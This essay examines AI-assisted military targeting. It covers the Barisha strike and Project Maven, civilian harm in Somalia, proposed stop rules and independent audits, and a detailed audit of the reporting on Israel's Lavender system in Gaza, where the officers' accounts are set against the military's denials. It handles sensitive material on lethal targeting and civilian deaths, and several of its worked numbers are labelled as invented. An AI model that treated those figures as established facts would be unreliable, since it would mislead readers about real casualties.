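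The Barisha strike of 2019 shows how long a person's status can stay unresolved, even after a famous operation. On the night of 26 October, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

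The Pentagon said the three men were combatants who had ignored warning shots. Its confidential report on the strike, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit, only weakly supports this. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that an aircraft fired the warning shots only 15 to 20 metres ahead of the moving van. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot took explosions after the first hit to mean the van carried weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. The military made a similar claim about the Kabul strike of 2021 and later admitted that it was wrong.

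An analyst had recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants. In 2023, Central Command told NPR that it had no record of such a document. The Pentagon had questioned the truthfulness of NPR's sources but apparently never contacted Barakat. Central Command called the allegations "not credible" and at first had no plans to reassess them. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) then reported a second review, meant to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. The military has never released the result, according to Shabibi.

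Nothing published shows that Maven labelled the men as fighters. The software reportedly detected a vehicle, and people inferred hostile intent from its approach. A log could show what the screen displayed and what else the commander knew, but no such log is public.

### Comparing the sources

An intelligence review can use intercepts and informants that outsiders may never see. But it may start from the same misleading records the force used, or treat a lack of information as evidence that no civilians were harmed. Responsible Statecraft (2021) noted that in July 2021, Africa Command initially assessed that a strike in Somalia had harmed no civilians "given the remote nature" of the place. Reviewers from another agency would have less reason to defend the attack. It would also help if they judged the file without knowing whether the force had attacked the person.

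Families, employers and neighbours can explain how a man spent his days. The Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, has receipts showing he took olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts support his account, although a part-time fighter could have them too. Relatives may not know a man had joined an armed group, or may deny it out of fear or in the hope of compensation. The group may tell witnesses what to say. Documents from before the attack are usually more reliable than later statements, because nobody had a reason to invent them.

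Casualty monitors compare many local reports and can work without the force's cooperation. Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources, according to The Intercept (2020). Monitors will miss deaths where nobody dares to report them, and may blame the wrong air force. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that monitors who use broad criteria for including covert American strikes also risk counting attacks by others. Monitors also differ from one another. For 2018, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* counts two to eight civilians killed in 45 US air and drone strikes.

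Outside and official counts can differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. An auditor can't correct official figures by multiplying them by a fixed number, because the gap varies between campaigns. According to Airwars, the United States conceded over a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul, but only 3 per cent of even the most conservative estimate for Deir Ezzor.

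Official reviews sometimes confirm what monitors found. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before, both of which Airwars had documented, had killed more than 140 civilians (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*). But the attacker still decides who counts as a civilian and which deaths to examine. The Pentagon's total of 153 civilians killed in 2025 leaves out everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes.

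Auditors should use sources that are likely to err for different reasons and keep a separate category for cases they can't settle. In an invented example, they examine 300 people whom the force killed after a nomination. They establish that 180 were lawful targets and 20 were not, but can't settle the other 100. The wrong-nomination rate is between 7 per cent, if all 100 were lawful targets, and 40 per cent, if none were. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives 10 per cent, which is right only if they have the same share of wrong nominations as the settled ones. They probably don't, because a force tends to know more about established fighters than about van drivers.

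Auditors can often narrow the range by studying people whom the force nominated but did not attack, perhaps because it lost track of them or arrested them. These people can give their own accounts, but they may differ from those who died, and a confession in custody may be false.

Even when a person's status stays unknown, auditors can judge whether the evidence at the time justified the nomination. If it didn't, the nomination was a failure even if the person later turns out to have been a fighter. This judgment can't replace an inquiry into the person's actual status, because a force that checks only whether its decisions were reasonable won't learn how often they were wrong. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department lawyer, criticised the Barisha report for focusing on whether the troops had acted reasonably without properly assessing whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants.

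### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived. According to Manson, the software reached Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. The analysis uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

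| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths would be expected from the larger number of strikes alone. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone could produce a difference of that size about one time in four.

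Policy changed around the same time as the software. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Under Obama, US forces could generally target only members of the armed group al-Shabab who threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination beforehand. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

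Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the number of mistakes, even without Maven. Comparing the periods before and after December 2017 can't separate their effects from Maven's. The directive falls within the earlier period, so that period's last nine months already reflect some of the looser rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed.

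The analysis found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair criticism of the advocates, but the same data can't show that Maven increased harm or failed to prevent some of it. Manson reports that the first models' accuracy in detecting objects was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. The Intercept doesn't report that these figures applied to Somalia, and developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there.

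Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon. Africa Command's own figures can't settle the question, because the command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 but did not acknowledge harming anyone that year.

A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would need a log of what the software contributed to each strike. Outsiders now have less information than in 2019. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and that US forces had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the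 start of December.

### When to stop using the assistant

It can take years to establish who the dead were, but the log can reveal some problems within days. The force should stop using the assistant for nominations if any of these signals appears (the figures are invented, and each force would need limits based on its own normal variation):

- Review time falls sharply. If the median drops from ten minutes to four while the files remain equally complicated, reviewers have probably stopped opening the evidence.
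- The threshold changes and no reason is on file. Even a small change should stop use at once, because nobody can show that an authorised person made it.
- Deferrals drop. If the assistant used to defer 30 per cent of cases and now defers 10, either the evidence has improved or the assistant has begun to guess. Unless someone can point to the new evidence, the force should assume that it is guessing.
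- Errors cluster in one group. If nine of 12 confirmed wrong nominations concern ambulance crews, who make up a tenth of all nominations, chance is not a realistic explanation.

A stop should block new nominations and hold every pending attack that depends on a nomination. The assistant can still display records and warn of civilians nearby. The software should impose the stop automatically, and somebody who isn't responsible for producing targets should decide when to lift it.

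Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should also trigger a suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which developers stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. The ICRC has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability or legality. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, but Hudson points out that the bill contains no automatic pause.

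Requiring credible evidence and limiting the pause to comparable missions reduces the risk that an enemy might fake reports of civilian deaths to switch off a useful system. Analysts may make more mistakes without the assistant, but the force can't know this until it measures error rates with and without it. Until then, the force should postpone any attack that can wait.

### Who could audit a secret system

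Casualty monitors can examine the results of attacks but not the classified logs. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, can have the necessary security clearances, but the government they oversee can fire them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration fired inspectors general and ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

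The Pentagon also has an office that oversees its responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this office had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

A parliamentary audit office is probably the best body to audit the system, because the defence ministry can't dismiss its staff. It would need auditors with security clearances, specialists who understand the models, and the power to draw its own random sample. Each day the ministry could send it a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone later altered an entry, the code would no longer match, so the office could detect tampering without holding the secret records.

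The office could then publish the number of cases it checked, errors it found, cases it could not settle and times the force had to stop using the assistant. A fighter couldn't learn from an error rate which signs to avoid, though a ministry might argue that even these totals would help the enemy.

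## Applying the audit to the reporting on Lavender

Outsiders can't audit Lavender in this way, because Israel's military has not let them see its logs. They have testimony from Israeli officers, nearly all of it anonymous, and the military's written denials. The audit's questions still help show where the officers and the military contradict each other, where they are describing different things, and which documents could resolve the disagreement.

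### The officers' account

Yuval Abraham's *Lavender*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call on 3 April 2024, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI to find people to attack. They said that the Lavender system rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets, most of them junior.

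According to the officers, the army turned to the software after a change of policy. In earlier wars, it bombed people at home with civilians nearby only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff investigated each one at length. After 7 October, the army extended such strikes to every member of Hamas's military wing. Staff could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters.

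Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

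### The military's reply

The military rejects this account in a reply that The Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and says analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful. It also rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

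The Israeli military gave more detail on its website on 18 June 2024, in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024). It said that a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate requires a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack. Under the procedure, an analyst may consult Lavender, but a person's inclusion in it can never be the sole basis for treating them as a target. The military also said that such tools make its analysis more precise and less prone to error.

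The military and the officers contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant, and the public evidence favours the officers. In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. Abraham obtained footage in which the speaker says that his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, though he adds that people make the final decisions. The military's denial could still be accurate if it had stopped using the tool by April 2024, but it did not claim this in either statement.

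Much of the remaining conflict may be between rules and practice. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott suggests that the military is describing how its process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing how people used the tools in the first weeks of the war. The military's June statement supports this reading. In it, the military discusses the regulations "in force" and says it updates its procedure as needed. The statement therefore can't show which rules applied in October 2023 or whether anyone followed them.

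### How much the later reports confirm

*The Machine Did It Coldly* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), which The Guardian published at almost the same time as Abraham's story, reports that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets "at one stage". This is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, provides a better test. It draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them confirmed that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Two said the army used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly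 trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

The same investigation describes a less uniform process than Abraham's officers did. It took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings as targets. One person thought it acceptable to halve the intelligence work in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work". Reviewers may have checked some people carefully and others hardly at all, depending on the unit, the week and the target's rank. Unlike interviews, a log would show how often each happened.

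Soldiers also used facial recognition to compare photographs of people at home with images of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people matched were still active members. According to Ynetnews, three Israeli intelligence officials separately told The New York Times that Israel uses facial recognition in Gaza.

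Two of the officers who spoke to Abraham said the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and according to The Washington Post, The New York Times later reported a limit of 20. The military insists that it assesses each strike individually. Such a limit matters for proportionality, but it does not help determine whether the intended target was a fighter.

In 2025 the military told the Associated Press that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The documentary film *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, came out in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigations. That is four times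 as many witnesses as in 2024, but the film is not a fully independent check, because Abraham is one of its two directors and The Guardian produced it. In their announcement of *NAZA*, Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional, a larger claim than that the army handled doubt badly.

### The audit

| Step | Officers' account | Military's reply | What the assistant should have done | What would settle it |
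|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | All members of the military wing; at times a broader group | Members of an organised armed group, and people directly participating in hostilities | Kept to a written list of classes | The standing procedure of October 2023 |
| Features and labels | Signs such as shared chat groups; civil defence workers in the training data | Lavender organises existing intelligence and its data is verified | Left disputed labels out of training | The labelling instructions and a sample of labelled files |
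| Threshold | Lower on days when targets ran out | No figure or rule given | Kept the threshold until a senior official lowered it | Every threshold change, with its date and order |
| Response to doubt | Officers "treated statistically" any mistakes | Analysts examine each target individually | Flagged, deferred or refused, person by person | The output for a random sample of marked people |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check the sex | Independent examination, then an officer's approval | Asked for evidence it had not used | Review times, records opened and rejections |
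| Location | Strikes hours after an alert, sometimes without a new check | The military reviews targets before strikes | Let each location expire quickly | The times of alerts, rechecks and strikes |
| Records | No check afterwards on who had died, if the target was junior | The military examines exceptional incidents | Logged an outcome, or "unknown", for everyone | Post-strike assessments, and a count of strikes without one |

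### Whom the software was looking for

The military's published definition covers anyone identified as a member of an armed group's military wing. This is broader than the ICRC's definition, which requires a lasting combat role, but the United States and others also use membership as the test. A civil defence worker who does no fighting falls outside both definitions. B. told Abraham that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, "the machine started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". If B.'s account is correct, Lavender was marking people whom the military's own rule protects, unless they also belonged to the military wing or took part in the fighting.

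Another source called the boundary vague and asked whether it included someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left the group. An assistant that handled doubt properly would have deferred in both cases. A former member who now sells vegetables is a civilian, but his file may still consist mostly of his old contacts.

The training method adds another difficulty. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique described in the 2023 talk as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the model a list of known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown, and the model learns what distinguishes the listed people from the rest. In a simple version, the model estimates the chance that someone is on the list. Because the list is incomplete, that chance is lower than the chance that they are a member.

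If the listed people are a random sample of all members, developers can calculate the probability that a person is a member by dividing his probability of being on the list by the share of members already listed. Suppose a man's records give him a 15 per cent chance of being on the list (all figures are invented). His chance of being a member is 75 per cent if the list contains one in five members, but 60 per cent if it contains one in four. The military would therefore have to know how many members it had not yet found to calculate this probability.

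The list of known members was probably not a random sample either. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the people on the list were presumably more senior or more active. A model trained on them may be poor at recognising junior operatives such as part-time guards, and most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the technique is not adequate for informing decisions about lawful targets. That seems right if its output determines who is a target. If it only suggests whom an analyst should investigate, as the military maintains, a rough ranking could still be useful.

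### What the 90 per cent figure can and cannot show

Since staff drew the sample from people Lavender had selected, the 10 per cent error is a wrong-nomination rate. If 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were civilians, they would be about 0.16 per cent of the civilians in a population of 2.3 million, so a defender of the system could say, accurately but misleadingly, that it left more than 99.8 per cent of Gaza's civilians unmarked.

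The sample size, "several hundred", is too vague to calculate an exact margin of error. If the sample was 300 people, a 10 per cent error rate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 14 per cent. For 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 5,150 were wrongly marked. This range accounts only for sampling error, and the other uncertainties are probably larger.

It is unclear what the checkers counted as an error. Abraham writes in one passage that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that 10 per cent of the people it marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk could be affiliated with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkers confirmed 90 of every 100 people as affiliated, but 15 of those 90 had only civilian jobs. The army's error rate would be 10 per cent,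 but 25 of the 100 would not be lawful targets.

The sample may also have differed from the later list. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom 20 per cent were civilians (again, invented figures). The list would then include 5,400 wrongly marked people, or 15 per cent, which is above the top of the interval. Families were also fleeing and changing phones during those weeks, which could have raised the error rate even at the old threshold.

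None of these figures is a number of deaths. Some marked people were never found, and others may have survived a strike. But an attack on one wrongly marked man at home could also kill his whole family. B. said "we took out thousands of people", and another officer claimed to have authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, but neither gave a total for Lavender. To count the victims of wrong nominations, auditors would have to match the list against the strikes and the dead.

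### A threshold that followed demand

According to B., superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets, and on days when there weren't enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A shortage of targets changes nothing about a marked man, so it would not justify lowering the threshold under the proposed rule.

The threshold formula makes the practice look worse. One officer called the junior men "garbage targets", and another said the army didn't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. If leaving such a man off the target list does little harm, the threshold for nominating him should be higher than for a commander. The officers described roughly the reverse, with the army investigating senior commanders individually but accepting the software's margin of error for junior men.

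B. defended the use of Lavender on the grounds that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If grieving analysts working alone would have been wrong about 20 per cent of the people they chose, each person on a list with a 10 per cent error rate would be less likely to be there by mistake. But the army would need the analysts' error rate from the same weeks to show this. Even a more accurate list could contain more civilians than the analysts' list if it were many times longer.

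### Twenty seconds, and whose voice it was

Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If a third of them were on duty at any time, they had about 2,400 working hours a day, enough to give every marked person half an hour in about eight days. They had other work, and not all of them were analysts, so it might have taken a month or more. Even so, the estimate makes it harder to argue that there was no time for more than a glance at men who were not expected to attack that day.

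The reviewers may also have had the most useful evidence, recordings of the person using the phone. B. said that it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is male or female, which suggests that at least some reviewers listened to recordings. B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking the speaker's sex wouldn't reveal that a phone had passed from one man to another. Reviewers could have caught many of these errors by comparing the voice with an earlier recording of the Hamas member, if the army had one.

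An assistant built to handle doubt would have asked the reviewer that question whenever a phone's overnight location or regular contacts changed. It would also have deferred to the reviewer when two people shared a name and nickname, another source of error the officers mentioned. If there was no recording, or nobody had time to listen to it, the man would have stayed off the list.

Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on an algorithm. A former senior military official told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to the leadership did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could open the underlying information, but the people reading the report saw only the conclusion. The military answers that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, but a signature does not show what the officer looked at.

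### From the phone to the house

Even a correct nomination can lead to an attack on the wrong people. One officer described a target who was at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the house at three in the morning, after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers told Abraham that they had witnessed a strike on a private home where the target turned out not to be home.

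Seven hours is plenty of time to check again, unless the army had no way of observing the house. An assistant should let a location expire after a short time and hold the attack until someone has confirmed the location again. The officers said that someone sometimes did confirm it again, but that at other times it was enough for the man to have been home within the last few hours.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, though it could not confirm the technical details. The organization considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish where a particular person is, especially when people keep changing phones and the network is damaged.

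Adding people to the tracking system apparently required little authority. One officer described adding about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect the decision seemed serious. Under the rule proposed earlier, a change of that size would have needed a senior official's approval.

The officers said the estimate of how many other people were in the house was also crude. Software took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. A house with ten residents in a neighbourhood thought to be half empty was counted as holding five people, although it might have been empty or full of displaced relatives. The military says it uses various methods to make its estimates as accurate as possible.

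### The missing outcomes

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. They learned from the air force whether it had hit the building, then moved on to the next target.

If this is true, the sample from the second week was probably the last good measure of Lavender's accuracy for junior targets. The army could have changed the definition, the threshold and the population being searched without noticing a rise in errors. It would also have had no sound basis for claiming later that the tools had reduced mistakes. The military told The Washington Post that the tools had "minimised collateral damage", and the most natural evidence for that would be post-strike assessments of junior targets.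 RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

### How lawyers read the case

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, and Gal Dahan say Lavender is used at a very preliminary stage of targeting. According to Elliott's summary of their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes reject them. If they also reviewed the recommendations about junior men, the 20-second check was only one of several steps. The rejection records would show whether they did, though a high rejection rate alone wouldn't prove that they rejected the right people.

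Elliott doubts that the reviews were thorough. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at a time. But this would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, far more than 20 seconds. The strikes also came before the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, and many of the targets may have been known sites. The figures are evidence of haste in the first week, but they don't show how anyone reviewed Lavender's nominations.

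Brian Cox, the retired army lawyer who dismissed the American presumption of civilian status as a mere definition, disputes much of Elliott's analysis in a published comment. He argues that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target, that intelligence and operations staff rightly work closely together, and that readers should treat anonymous sources with great caution. He finds it equally reasonable to conclude from the facts that the military used technology to comply with the law. Cox is right that a lawyer needn't review every target, because the duty to verify falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack. But to support his reading of the facts, he needs evidence that somebody verified the targets, and a written procedure doesn't show that anyone did.

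In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German outlet Netzpolitik, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their June 2026 paper on Lavender. They conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Woodcock describes the score as the probability that a person belongs to, or is close to, a militant group, and says that everyone above the threshold becomes a target for military strikes. Closeness to a group doesn't make anyone a lawful target, so a system that worked this way would break the rule of distinction by design. But the military denies that Lavender works this way, and much of what the two researchers know about it comes from the disputed reporting.

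A known error rate of 10 per cent does not settle the legal question by itself, because the law doesn't require certainty and sets no percentage. The officers' allegations about individuals are more damaging. According to one officer, the protocol was to go ahead even when nobody was sure that the machine was right about a person, because its results were statistically acceptable. The doubt rule protects each person whose status is in doubt, and a list's average accuracy can't remove a specific doubt about one man's phone. If an attack could wait until he came home, and a recording or a second source was available, it is hard to see how checking his sex could count as doing everything feasible to verify the target.

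Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, raises a different objection. Under the laws of war, attacks are judged one at a time, so thousands of separately approved strikes can each look defensible while nobody examines their combined result. Article 57 doesn't limit the number of mistakes in a campaign, but the duty to take feasible precautions also covers the choice of how to identify targets, as Wolf argues. If the officers are right, whoever approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists knew that about one person in ten was there by mistake. That approval was itself a targeting decision, and it affected thousands of people before anyone reviewed their individual cases.
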